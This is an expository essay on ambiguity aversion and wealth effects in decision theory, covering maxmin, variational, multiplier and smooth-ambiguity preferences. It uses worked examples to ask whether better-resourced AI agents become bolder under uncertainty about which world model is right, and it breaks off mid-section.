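# Wealth, ambiguity aversion and the boldness of AI agents under model uncertainty

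## The question and the ideas it rests on

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over comparable options with unknown ones. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, and some of their evidence suggests that people mind unknown probabilities less when they are better off. If the same held for AI agents, they would become bolder under uncertainty as they gained resources or skill, though this depends a good deal on what "better off" and "bolder" mean for such agents.

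Suppose an AI agent sets prices for an online shop. Its usual pricing plan has a long record of bringing in $100 of extra profit in half of all weeks and nothing in the other half. A new plan would also bring in $100 or nothing each week, but the agent has never tried it, and its chance of success depends on why customers buy. The new plan works in 80% of weeks if customers mostly compare prices, and in 20% if they mostly buy out of habit. Each of these accounts of customers is a world model, meaning a description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and the agent cannot tell which one is right.

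An agent that considers the two models equally likely can average their probabilities (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5) and conclude that the plans are equally good. Many people would instead give up some money to keep the plan whose odds they know.

### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where numerical probabilities apply, from a deeper uncertainty, where they do not. Skeptics doubted that the difference mattered for behavior. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage had shown how to infer people's probabilities from the bets they accept, so if someone's bets are consistent enough, all of their uncertainty can be treated as risk. In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described bets for which this method fails.

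Ellsberg asked people about bets on two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each color, while Urn I may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A correct bet on the color of one ball pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. Most people did not care which color they bet on within either urn, but they preferred Urn II to Urn I whether they were betting on red or on black. No set of probabilities fits both preferences, because they imply that red and black are each likelier in Urn II, yet the two chances must add up to 1 in each urn. A small minority preferred Urn I for both bets, which is inconsistent in the opposite direction.

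Ellsberg used another urn to isolate the assumption that people violate, Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow now wins for both bets, so the shared payoff affects the choice.

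Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but he pointed to a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman that strongly supported the two-urn finding. He was more impressed that people, including Savage, stood by their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms. People who had seen a small sample of balls from Urn I, half of them red and half black, would pay somewhat more to draw from that urn, but still much less than they would pay to draw from Urn II.

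The prizes are the same in both urns, and someone who has no favorite color in Urn I presumably rates its odds as even. The urns differ in the quality of the information behind that estimate, which depends on how much there is, how reliable it is, and whether the different pieces agree. Ellsberg called this the information's ambiguity. In usage that grew out of his work, risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, and ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown probabilities. Ellsberg expected little ambiguity in familiar production decisions and a lot in the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. One of the shop agent's two plans involves little ambiguity, and the other involves a lot.

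The pessimism behind the urn choices must be about the odds rather than the payoffs, because every bet has the same best and worst outcomes. In Ellsberg's summary, people act as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best guess suggests, though they do not actually expect the worst.

### Acts, utility and certainty equivalents

Decision theorists describe such choices in terms that go back to Savage. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997) use these terms to define ambiguity aversion in *Ambiguity Made Precise*. A state is one way the world might turn out, such as "the ball is red". An act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state. For example, a bet on red is an act that pays $100 in the red state and $0 in the black state. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state.

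Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An expected-utility agent ranks acts by their average utility, weighting each state by its probability. The certainty equivalent of an act is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the act. Suppose someone would sell a bet on Urn II for no less than $45, but would sell the same bet on Urn I for as little as $30. These prices are the bets' certainty equivalents, and the $15 difference is how much the ambiguity lowers the bet's value to that person.

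A low certainty equivalent does not by itself show ambiguity aversion. Ghirardato and Marinacci imagine two people facing an urn of black and red balls whose composition neither knows. Both treat the colors as equally likely and maximize expected utility, but the first gets x units of utility from x dollars and the second gets √x. For a bet that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, the first person's certainty equivalent is $50. The second expects 0.5 × √100 = 5 units of utility, the same as from a sure $25. If each were offered $40 for the bet, the first would keep it and the second would sell it, although ambiguity affects neither choice. The difference is due entirely to risk aversion, a dislike of gambles with known odds.

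For this reason Ghirardato and Marinacci compare ambiguity aversion only between agents with the same utility function. The more ambiguity averse of two such agents is the one that takes the sure amount whenever the other does, and perhaps in other cases too.

### Wealth and the attitude to risk

Economists studied how wealth changes risk aversion well before they studied how it changes ambiguity aversion. Kenneth Arrow, who with John Pratt built the standard theory of risk aversion in the 1960s, thought the effect of wealth was "of the greatest importance for prediction of economic reactions" to uncertainty. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci quote this remark in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects* (2019) and add that it would seem to apply even more under ambiguity.

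The Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion at wealth w is

r(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w),

where u′ is the extra utility from one more dollar and u″ is the rate at which that extra utility changes as wealth grows. The faster an additional dollar loses its value, the larger r is. The measure bears directly on prices. The risk premium of a gamble is its average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, and Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, restate Pratt's result that if r falls with wealth, the premium for any particular lottery falls too.

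That pattern is called decreasing absolute risk aversion. It can also be defined purely in terms of choices: an agent that accepts a gamble at one level of wealth accepts it at every higher level. Nielsen (2003), in *Monotone Risk Aversion*, traces this definition to the economist Menahem Yaari and notes that it is equivalent to Pratt's condition on the premium.

Logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, is an example, since r(w) = 1/w falls as wealth rises. An agent with this utility function and $1,000 declines a coin toss that wins $105 or loses $100, because facing the toss is worth the same to it as having √(1,105 × 900), or about $997, for certain. An agent with the same utility function and $10,000 accepts the same toss, because the equivalent certain amount is √(10,105 × 9,900), or about $10,002.

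With constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), wealth makes no such difference. The usual example is exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−αw) with α > 0, for which r(w) = α everywhere. Adding a fixed sum k to wealth multiplies the expected utility of every gamble by the same positive number, e^(−αk), so it does not change their ranking. Linear utility, the risk-neutral case, also has this property. CARA agents are convenient for studying ambiguity because if one becomes bolder as it grows richer, a change in its attitude to risk cannot be the reason.

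Wealth also affects how much an agent stakes. According to the teaching site EconPort, an agent with decreasing absolute risk aversion holds more dollars in risky assets as its wealth rises, while one with constant absolute risk aversion holds the same amount. The share of wealth held in risky assets need not rise with the dollar amount. Pratt, in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964, reprinted in 1992), also considered risks as a proportion of total assets, for which the measure of risk aversion is w × r(w). For logarithmic utility, this measure equals 1 at every level of wealth, so the agent keeps the same share of its wealth in risky assets as it grows richer.

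### World models as states

In the urn examples, the states are the colors of the balls. For an agent that is unsure how its environment works, it is more useful to treat the candidate world models as the states. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, distinguishes two layers of uncertainty. Each mechanism that might generate events assigns a probability to each outcome, which is uncertainty within a model. When the agent's information does not single out one mechanism, the agent also faces uncertainty across models, and in that sense the probabilities are unknown.

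Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show how to turn this into acts. Start with a plan that pays some amount in each detailed circumstance. Work out how likely each payoff is if the first model is right, then do the same for every other model. The plan is now an act whose states are models and whose outcome in each state is a lottery with known odds. For the shop agent the result looks like this, with a sure payment added for comparison:

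| Option | If customers compare prices | If customers buy out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual plan | 50% chance of $100 | 50% chance of $100 |
| New plan | 80% chance of $100 | 20% chance of $100 |
| Sure payment | $40 | $40 |

The usual plan has become a constant act, because it gives the same lottery whichever model is right. It therefore carries risk but no ambiguity, while the new plan carries both.

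The translation assumes that the agent is indifferent between two plans if they have the same distribution of payoffs under every model. If the agent has $1,000 in the bank, every payoff in every cell then goes up by $1,000 and the odds stay the same.

Separating the two layers lets an agent treat them differently. Suppose an agent has linear utility, so it is neutral to risk. If it averages across the models with equal weights, it values the new plan at $50 and prefers it to the sure $40. If it instead has maxmin preferences, it judges an act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions, so it values the plan at $20 and takes the $40.

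So far one of the agent's two models is assumed to be right, but both may be wrong. Customers might respond to something that neither model includes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for doubt about which model in a set is correct, and "misspecification" for the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. The distinction is central to *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), whose example is a policymaker choosing among climate models that are all simplifications. The paper represents concern about misspecification with a form of variational preferences, which also take account of distributions outside the set but give less weight to the less plausible ones. The argument about wealth and boldness concerns model uncertainty in the narrower sense of doubt about which candidate model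 is right.

### From better off to bolder

"Bolder" has two senses here. An agent may accept an uncertain act that it refused before, as the shop agent would if it took the new plan after preferring the sure $40. The 2025 paper by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues uses this sense when it describes an agent as "bold enough" to prefer an uncertain option to a sure one. An agent may also stake more on an uncertain act, for instance by running the new plan on fifty products instead of five. Under risk alone, decreasing absolute risk aversion leads to both. They are still observed differently, because an agent already running the plan on five products has accepted it and can only raise its stake.

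The argument that a more capable AI agent will be bolder then goes as follows:

1. Ambiguity aversion falls as an agent becomes better off.
2. An AI agent with more resources or more competence is better off in the sense that premise 1 requires.
3. The ambiguity that the agent faces stays the same as its resources or competence grow.
4. Therefore an AI agent with more resources or more competence acts more boldly when it is unsure which of its world models is right.

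Premise 1 is a claim about attitudes, in which "better off" can mean that either a fixed sum of money or a fixed amount of utility is added to every outcome. Premise 2 has to cover both a larger budget, which raises all outcomes equally, and greater skill, which may raise the payoffs of only some acts. Premise 3 rules out learning. If a shop agent had run enough trials to find out why its customers buy, it would be choosing between known odds, and its attitude to ambiguity would no longer affect its choice.

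The argument also assumes that the agent's attitude to risk is fixed. Suppose the shop agent chose a sure $40 over the new plan when it had $1,000, but chooses the plan now that it has $10,000. It may have become less averse to ambiguity, as the argument predicts. But it may equally have become less averse to gambles with known odds, like the agent with logarithmic utility, or have learned something about its customers as its wealth grew. The shop's owner couldn't tell from the switch alone which of these had happened.

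## How maxmin and variational preferences produce caution

The shop agent valued its new plan at $50 when it averaged its two models and at $20 when it judged the plan by the worse one. Whether a better-off agent would close that gap depends on the rule behind its caution. Under several of the best-known rules, raising the utility of every outcome by the same amount changes none of the agent's choices, which bears directly on premise 1.

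Suppose a new plan gives an agent 10 units of utility if model A is right and 0 if model B is right, while a safe plan gives it 4 either way. Because these payoffs are in utility, they already reflect the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that gives the two models equal weight values the new plan at 5 and takes it.

### Maxmin preferences

An agent with maxmin preferences works with a set C of probability distributions over the models. It values an act f at

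V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the distribution p. Let C contain every distribution that gives model A a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The new plan's expected utility is 10 times the weight on A, so its lowest value is 3, and the agent keeps the safe plan.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived this rule from axioms about choices. To explain how people choose between Ellsberg's urns, they suppose that a person with too little information to settle on one distribution considers several and judges each act by the one least favorable to it. Four of their six axioms are routine. They require that the agent can rank all acts consistently, that small changes in probabilities do not make its ranking jump, that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and that the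 agent is not indifferent between all acts. The other two, uncertainty aversion and certainty independence, concern mixtures, in which a lottery with known odds decides which of two acts' outcomes the agent receives.

Uncertainty aversion requires that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The maxmin agent values a mirror plan, worth 0 under model A and 10 under model B, at 3, the same as the new plan. But if the agent flips a fair coin to choose between the two plans, its expected utility is 5 whichever model is right. The coin flip removes the ambiguity, so the agent prefers the mixture to either plan alone.

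Such hedging conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing two acts with any third act leave the agent's preference between them unchanged. The new plan and the mirror plan are equally good, but if the agent mixes each half and half with the mirror plan, the first becomes worth 5 while the second is still the mirror plan, worth 3. Certainty independence therefore applies the requirement only when the third act is constant. A constant act pays the same under every model, so it cannot offset a plan's weakness under one of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily, which makes them less likely to reverse their preference.

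By their theorem, an agent that satisfies the axioms ranks acts by the maxmin formula for some utility function and some set C, and any agent that uses the formula satisfies all of the axioms except possibly the last routine one. The agent's choices also determine C uniquely, but they do not show why C has the size it has. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) point out in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* that a large set can reflect scarce information, a cautious attitude, or both. If the range of weights on model A narrowed to 0.45–0.55, the agent would value the new plan at 4.5 and take it, whether the range narrowed because the agent had learned more or because it disliked ambiguity less.

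The same paper connects these rules to machine learning. Engineers who use distributionally robust optimization choose a system's parameters to minimize the highest expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. This is the maxmin rule with losses in place of utilities, so a designer can deliberately build this kind of caution into a system.

### Variational and multiplier preferences

The set C has a sharp edge. In the example, the agent takes a weight of 0.30 on model A fully seriously and ignores a weight of 0.29. Variational preferences replace the edge with a cost c(p) for each distribution:

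V(f) = min over all p of (E_p[u(f)] + c(p)).

The penalty c is never negative and equals zero for at least one distribution. An implausible distribution has a high penalty, so it lowers the value of an act only if the act does very badly under it. In *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) characterized the agents that choose this way. In their formula, u represents the agent's attitude to risk and c represents its attitude to ambiguity. Maxmin preferences are the case where c is zero inside the set C and infinite outside it. If c is zero for a single distribution and infinite for all others, the agent maximizes expected utility.

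Multiplier preferences are another special case, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001 for macroeconomic models that may be slightly wrong. The agent has a best guess q, the reference distribution, but does not fully trust it. The cost of another distribution p is θ × R(p‖q), where

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × ln( p(s) / q(s) )

is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, and the sum runs over the states s. The number θ measures how far the agent trusts its best guess. With an infinite θ the agent maximizes expected utility under q, and a smaller θ makes it more cautious.

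An agent with equal reference weights and θ = 10 has a concern of strength 1/θ = 0.1. If model A's weight is 0.5, the new plan's expected utility is 5 and the penalty is 0, for a total of 5. If the weight is 0, the expected utility is 0 and the penalty is about 6.93, for a total of about 6.93. The total is lowest at a weight of about 0.27, where an expected utility of 2.69 and a penalty of 1.11 add up to 3.80. This agent also refuses the new plan, though by a smaller margin than the maxmin agent.

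Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives a formula that avoids the search over distributions:

V(f) = −θ × ln( E_q[ e^(−u(f)/θ) ] ).

For the new plan this is −10 × ln(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1), which is again about 3.80. The formula has the same exponential form as CARA utility, which makes it hard to infer an agent's attitudes from its choices. In Strzalecki's example, one agent has utility −e^(−x) and no concern about ambiguity, while another has linear utility and θ = 1. They make the same choices among all acts that pay a definite sum in each state.

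Bets with known odds distinguish the two agents, because the first is indifferent between Ellsberg's two urns and the second prefers the urn with the known mix. Strzalecki proposes measuring θ by the gap between the prices an agent puts on the same bet for each urn. For example, if someone with linear utility in dollars values a $100 bet at $50 on the known urn and $38 on the unknown one, the implied θ is about 100.

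Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any meaningful axioms would single out multiplier preferences, because relative entropy is such a specific formula. Strzalecki found that Savage's axioms do. A variational agent has multiplier preferences exactly when it also satisfies three axioms: the sure-thing principle, an axiom on comparing how likely events are, and a continuity axiom. Such an agent can still avoid ambiguity, because it is more averse to uncertainty about the state than to lotteries with known odds.

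### Certainty independence and its weaker form

Variational preferences satisfy the same axioms as maxmin preferences, except that a weaker axiom replaces certainty independence and there is a technical change to continuity.

Suppose the agent must choose between the new plan and the safe plan, but its choice takes effect only if a coin lands heads. On tails it receives some fixed outcome x whatever it chose. Certainty independence requires the agent to choose as it would without the coin, for every x and every coin, fair or biased. Weak certainty independence requires only that, for a given coin, the choice does not depend on x. The agent may still choose differently when the coin has a different bias or when there is no coin.

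Replacing x with a better outcome adds the same utility to the payoffs of both plans under both models, while changing the coin's bias scales the differences between the payoffs. The weaker axiom therefore rules out any effect of the baseline, and the full axiom also rules out any effect of the size of the stakes. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) puts this in terms from risk theory. Certainty independence is equivalent to both constant absolute and constant relative ambiguity aversion, whereas the weaker axiom implies only constant absolute ambiguity aversion.

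The table applies both kinds of change to the example.

| Change to every payoff | New plan under A / B | Safe plan | Maxmin value of new plan | Multiplier value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 0 | 4 | 3 (refuses) | 3.80 (refuses) |
| Add 100 | 110 / 100 | 104 | 103 (refuses) | 103.80 (refuses) |
| Divide by 10 | 1 / 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 (refuses) | 0.49 (accepts) |
| Multiply by 10 | 100 / 0 | 40 | 30 (refuses) | 6.93 (refuses) |

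### Raising the baseline

Adding 100 units to every payoff makes the agent much better off, yet each agent refuses the new plan by exactly the same margin as before. The proof is short. Let k be the amount added. The probabilities in any distribution p sum to 1, so E_p[u(f) + k] = E_p[u(f)] + k. The cost c(p) depends on the distribution and not on the payoffs. Hence

min over p of (E_p[u(f)] + k + c(p)) = V(f) + k.

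Adding k raises the value of every act by exactly k, so their ranking stays the same. The proof covers maxmin preferences, where the penalty on each prior is zero or infinite, and multiplier preferences, where it is θ times the relative entropy. In the closed formula for multiplier preferences, adding k multiplies the expectation by e^(−k/θ), and the logarithm turns this factor back into an added k.

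The invariance also follows from the weaker axiom, weak certainty independence, without either formula. Ball (2023), in *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations*, proves it roughly as follows. Suppose an act pays out if a fair coin lands heads and gives 0 on tails, and the agent finds it as good as a sure v. A sure v has the same expected utility as a bet that pays 2v on heads and 0 on tails, so the agent is indifferent between the act and the bet. Now change the tails payoff from 0 to k in both, which adds k/2 to the act's expected utility under every model. By the axiom, the agent is still indifferent, and since the bet is now worth v + k/2, the act is too.

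This invariance does not require pessimism. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, studies agents that satisfy weak certainty independence and the routine axioms but need not be averse to uncertainty. Even those that seek ambiguity have valuations that rise one for one with the baseline. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, describes a broad class of agents that may become more willing to bear uncertainty as they become better off. Within that class, the agents whose attitude stays constant are exactly those with variational preferences.

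Premise 1 of the argument for boldness is therefore false for all variational agents if "better off" means having the same amount of extra utility in every state. A higher baseline leaves their ranking of acts unchanged, so they do not become bolder in either sense, by accepting new acts or by choosing larger stakes. If utility is not linear in money, however, extra money can change the ranking, because the same sum may add different amounts of utility in different states.

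### Changing the size of the stakes

When every payoff shrinks to a tenth of its size, the maxmin agent still refuses the new plan, because it values the plan at 0.3 and the alternative at 0.4. The multiplier agent now accepts the plan, because it values it at about 0.49. Both agents have the same attitude to ambiguity as before, and the uncertainty about the models is unchanged.

To see why the agents differ, multiply every payoff by a positive number a. In the maxmin formula, a comes out in front of the minimum, so all values change in proportion and the ranking holds. In the variational formula the cost does not shrink along with the payoffs:

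min over p of (a × E_p[u(f)] + c(p)) = a × min over p of (E_p[u(f)] + c(p)/a).

Dividing the stakes by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the penalty on every distribution by ten, so the multiplier agent behaves as if its θ had risen from 10 to 100. The distribution that determines its valuation of the new plan now gives model A a weight of about 0.475, up from 0.27 and close to the reference weight of 0.5.

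The caution fades faster than the stakes shrink. For modest stakes, the multiplier value of an act is approximately its mean minus its variance divided by 2θ, with both calculated across models under the reference weights. When stakes fall to a tenth, the mean falls to a tenth and the variance to a hundredth. In the example, the deduction for ambiguity drops from 1.20 to about 0.0125. The agent already accepts the new plan once the stakes fall to about 82% of their original size.

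Large stakes, by contrast, make the multiplier agent extremely cautious. If the new plan is worth 0 under model B, its value to this agent can never exceed 10 × ln 2, or about 6.93, however much it pays under model A, whereas the maxmin value is always 30% of the payoff under A. An agent whose projects grow in proportion to its resources could therefore become less bold under the multiplier rule, refusing as a large firm the kind of plan it accepted as a small one. No variational agent becomes less averse to ambiguity as stakes grow, because c(p)/a is at least c(p) when a is below 1.

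Stakes also matter when the agent can choose them. Suppose the shop agent can run the new plan on any share of its products and the safe plan on the rest, and utility adds up across products. The maxmin agent still keeps every product on the safe plan. The multiplier agent puts about 41% (ln 1.5) of them on the new plan. It values this mix at 4.20, compared with 4 for the safe plan alone. Adding 100 to every payoff doesn't change that share.

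Changing the units of utility differs from changing the stakes because, as Strzalecki's theorem implies, θ must be rescaled along with utility. If a programmer counted utility in units ten times as large, the payoffs would become 1, 0 and 0.4, and θ would fall from 10 to 1. The agent would value the new plan at 0.38 and refuse it, as it did originally. If an AI agent's designers set θ as a fixed number, rescaling the reward without rescaling θ would change how cautiously the agent acts.

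### Planning over many steps

So far the agent has made one choice. An agent that plans ahead compares streams of payoffs, each depending on a sequence of uncertain events, or shocks. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) shows that two common assumptions about such planning rule out ambiguity aversion that changes with the level of utility.

Their first assumption is that preferences are recursive. The value of a plan is the utility of the current period plus a discounted certainty equivalent of what follows:

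V(now) = u(now) + β × I(V(next)),

where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and I turns the possible values of the next period into one number, with whatever caution the agent has. Dynamic programming relies on this structure. It requires that the agent does not overturn choices it made in advance, that its past payoffs do not affect its ranking of what remains, and that delaying two plans by one period does not change which is better. The second assumption is monotonicity: if one plan gives at least as much total discounted utility as another in every possible history, the agent ranks it at least as high.

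From these assumptions and some technical conditions, Marinacci and colleagues prove that when all outcomes improve by a fixed amount, the certainty equivalent rises by the same amount. This holds for both the one-step rule I and the rule the agent implicitly applies to total discounted utility at the outset, so the agent must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. The main reason is the condition on delay. If two plans are delayed by one period and preceded by the same payoff, their ranking must be the same whatever that payoff is. A better payoff raises both totals by the same amount, so adding the same amount to both totals cannot change the ranking.

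If the agent also likes to hedge, in the sense of the uncertainty aversion axiom, it must have variational preferences. These include both maxmin and multiplier preferences, so both kinds of response to the size of the stakes are still possible.

Suppose the shop agent plans this way over many weeks. A successful first year does not make it bolder, because past payoffs do not affect how it ranks its remaining options. A contract that guarantees it an extra 100 units next week does not make it bolder either, because the contract adds 100β to the value of every plan. The agent's certainty equivalents may change as shocks reveal information, but at each point they still rise one for one with the baseline, so any new boldness must come from what the agent has learned.

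Marinacci and colleagues suggest weakening monotonicity to allow both recursive planning and ambiguity aversion that varies with welfare. A small example illustrates the drawback. An agent that values two equally weighted possibilities a and b at √(a × b) does become bolder with a higher baseline. In the original example, it values the new plan at 0 and refuses it. With 100 added to every payoff, it values the plan at √(110 × 100), or about 104.9, and accepts it over the safe 104.

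Now let the agent plan recursively with β = 0.5, and offer it two plans whose later payoff depends on a shock of unknown probability:

- The late plan pays nothing now, then either 16 or 4. The discounted totals are 8 and 2.
- The early plan pays 2.5 now, then either 12 or 0. The discounted totals are 8.5 and 2.5.

The early plan is better by 0.5 however the shock turns out, but the agent values it at 2.5 + 0.5 × √(12 × 0) = 2.5 and the late plan at 0.5 × √(16 × 4) = 4, so it picks the late plan. Moving part of the payoff to the present lowers the baseline from which the agent judges the rest, so it judges the rest more cautiously. A maxmin agent with the earlier range of weights values the early plan at 4.3 and the late plan at 3.8, so it picks the early one.

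A designer would have good reason to avoid such choices. An agent that reliably avoids them and plans recursively cannot become bolder just because its utility baseline has risen. The theorem does not cover an agent that breaks one of the assumptions, and training does not guarantee that an AI agent will satisfy them.

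## What it means for ambiguity aversion to fall with wealth

An agent can become better off in utility or in money, and its ambiguity aversion may fall with one but not the other. For example, a higher utility baseline never changes the choices of agents with multiplier preferences, but some of these agents become less ambiguity averse when they receive money. Whether premise 1 of the argument for boldness holds therefore depends on whether wealth is measured in utility or in money.

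### Falling aversion measured in utility

Let U be the list of utilities that an act gives, one for each state, and let I(U) be the sure utility that the agent values as much as the act. Ambiguity aversion falls with utility if

I(U + k) ≥ I(U) + k for every U and every k ≥ 0.

For ambiguity aversion to fall as utility rises, adding k units of utility to every outcome of an act must raise the act's value by at least k. A safe alternative gains exactly k, so an ambiguous act that was preferred to it before is still preferred. If the act's value instead rises by at most k, ambiguity aversion rises with utility, and if it always rises by exactly k, ambiguity aversion is constant.

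*Mean-dispersion preferences and constant absolute uncertainty aversion* (Grant and Polak, 2013) studies aversion that stays constant as wealth changes. Its agents value an act at μ − ρ(d), where μ is the act's mean utility under some fixed distribution, d lists how far the utility in each state departs from that mean, and ρ is a penalty for the spread. Adding k to every outcome raises μ by k but leaves d, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. If a plan adds 10 units under model A and 0 under model B, with equal weight on each model, its mean is 5 above the baseline and the departures are +5 and −5, whether the baseline is 0 or 100. Aversion can fall with wealth only if the penalty also depends on how good the outcomes are overall.

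Xue (2018), in *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion*, states falling ambiguity aversion as an axiom about choices. Suppose again that an agent's choice takes effect only if a coin lands heads, and that on tails it receives a fixed outcome x. If the agent prefers an ambiguous act to a constant one, it must still do so when a better outcome replaces x, but a preference for the constant act may reverse.

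In Xue's example, a risk-neutral agent can choose between $45 + t for sure and an act that pays $100 + t in state 1 and $t in state 2. It thinks the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With maxmin preferences, it values the act at $40 + t, so it refuses the act whatever t is. The axiom allows an agent to refuse the act at t = 0 and accept it at t = 1,000, but not the reverse. It also allows an agent never to switch, because "decreasing" in this literature includes "constant".

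The axiom covers only choices between an ambiguous act and a constant one, but an agent that decides how much to stake compares ambiguous acts with each other. Xue notes that Chambers and colleagues proposed a stronger axiom in 2014, which also covers choices between an act and a mixture of that act with a constant one. The two axioms are equivalent for constant aversion, but for falling aversion the 2014 axiom rules out more agents.

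### Models in which aversion falls with utility

Xue extends the maxmin rule in two ways. An agent with weighted maxmin preferences considers both the lowest and the highest expected utility over its set of distributions, and values an act at

λ × lowest + (1 − λ) × highest,

where the weight λ can differ between acts. If aversion falls with utility, λ does not rise as the baseline does. In the example the act is worth λ(40 + t) + (1 − λ)(60 + t) = 60 + t − 20λ dollars, so the agent accepts it once λ is below 0.75. If λ is 0.9 at t = 0 and 0.5 at t = 1,000, the agent values the act at $42 against a sure $45, and later at $1,050 against a sure $1,045.

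Xue's other rule starts from a set K of best-guess distributions. The agent does not fully trust them, so it judges each act by its lowest expected utility over all distributions within a certain distance of K. This distance shrinks as the baseline rises. Suppose the best guess is that both states are equally likely. If the agent allows for an error of 10 percentage points, it values the act at $40 + t. It accepts the act once the error it allows for falls below 5 points.

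One of these rules suggests that the agent gives less attention to the worst case, and the other that it stops taking some distributions seriously. Yet Xue proves that, for agents that like to hedge and satisfy the routine axioms, falling aversion can always take either form, so the agent's choices alone cannot show which description is right. The shrinking neighborhood also looks much like learning, although the agent has received no information and only its baseline has changed. A test for falling aversion therefore has to hold the agent's information fixed.

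Even if ambiguity aversion falls with wealth, the agent may never accept a given act. As Xue explained in the 2012 version of this work, an act's value never exceeds its lowest expected utility over the best-guess set K. If K contains every probability of state 1 from 0.44 to 0.56, the act is worth at most $44 + t, so the agent never prefers it to $45 + t, whatever the baseline t. Maxmin preferences are the extreme case, in which K is the whole set and greater wealth cannot make the agent less cautious.

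Fabbri and colleagues obtain falling aversion from the variational formula instead, and they do not assume that the agent likes to hedge. Each act f comes with its own set C_f of cost functions, and the agent values the act at

max over c in C_f of min over p of (E_p[u(f)] + c(p)).

We can picture an optimistic self choosing the cost function and a pessimistic self then choosing the distribution. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, its set of cost functions includes all of the other's and possibly more. A better baseline can therefore give the optimistic self more to choose from.

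In one of their examples, an agent with multiplier preferences can exert effort to improve its odds. The effort is worthwhile only if it makes the plan at least as good as a fixed outside option. Suppose θ = 10, the outside option is worth 8, the models are equally likely without effort, and effort raises the probability of model A to 0.7. The plan that pays 10 or 0 has an expected utility of only 7 even with effort, so the agent uses the even odds, values the plan at 3.80 and prefers a safe 4. If every payoff of both plans rises by 2, the ambiguous plan has an expected utility of 9 with effort. This beats the outside option, so the agent uses the better odds, values the plan at 7.84 and prefers it to the safe 6.

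Because the definition is based only on choices, this agent's ambiguity aversion counts as having fallen, even though θ has stayed at 10. The agent changed its choice because a better baseline made it worth working to change the odds.

The smooth ambiguity model, which the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, gives more direct control. The agent assigns a prior weight μ(p) to each candidate distribution p and values an act at

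V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)]),

where φ is an increasing function. A concave φ makes the agent averse to differences in expected utility between the candidates, much as a concave u makes it averse to differences in money. Xue shows that, for concave φ, aversion falls with utility under every prior exactly when −φ″/φ′ never rises. This is the Arrow–Pratt measure, applied to expected utilities instead of wealth.

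An agent with φ(x) = √x values the plan that pays 10 or 0, with equal weights, at (√10/2)² = 2.5, so it prefers the safe 4. With a baseline of 2.25, the ambiguous plan pays 12.25 or 2.25 and is worth ((3.5 + 1.5)/2)² = 6.25, the same as the safe plan. Above that baseline, the agent takes the ambiguous plan. The planner in the previous section that valued two possibilities at √(a × b) has φ(x) = ln x, so its aversion also falls with wealth. It showed how such flexibility can hurt an agent that plans ahead. The exponential function φ(x) = −e^(−γx) has a constant −φ″/φ′, so it gives constant aversion. When the states are the models, its certainty equivalent is the multiplier formula with θ = 1/γ.

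### Falling aversion measured in wealth

Because a raise or a grant adds money rather than utility, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define falling aversion by adding a sum w to every payoff of every act and comparing the agent's choices with and without it. As in Ghirardato and Marinacci's comparison, at the level of wealth where the agent is less ambiguity averse, it must choose an ambiguous act over a constant one whenever it does so at the other level. Ambiguity aversion falls with wealth if, for any two levels of wealth, the agent is more ambiguity averse at the lower one.

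For the agents that this definition can classify, it comes down to a condition on prices. Let c(f) be the certainty equivalent of act f in money, and let f + w be the same act with w added to every payoff. Aversion falls with wealth when

c(f + w) ≥ c(f) + w for every act f and every w ≥ 0.

This is the earlier inequality in dollars instead of units of utility. If the agent's lowest selling price for an ambiguous bet is $30 when it is poor, its lowest price for the same bet must be at least $30 when it is rich.

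### Why the wealth definition requires CARA

Constant acts include gambles with known odds, so the comparison between the poorer and the richer self also covers choices between two such gambles. If the poorer self prefers one of them, the richer self must prefer it too.
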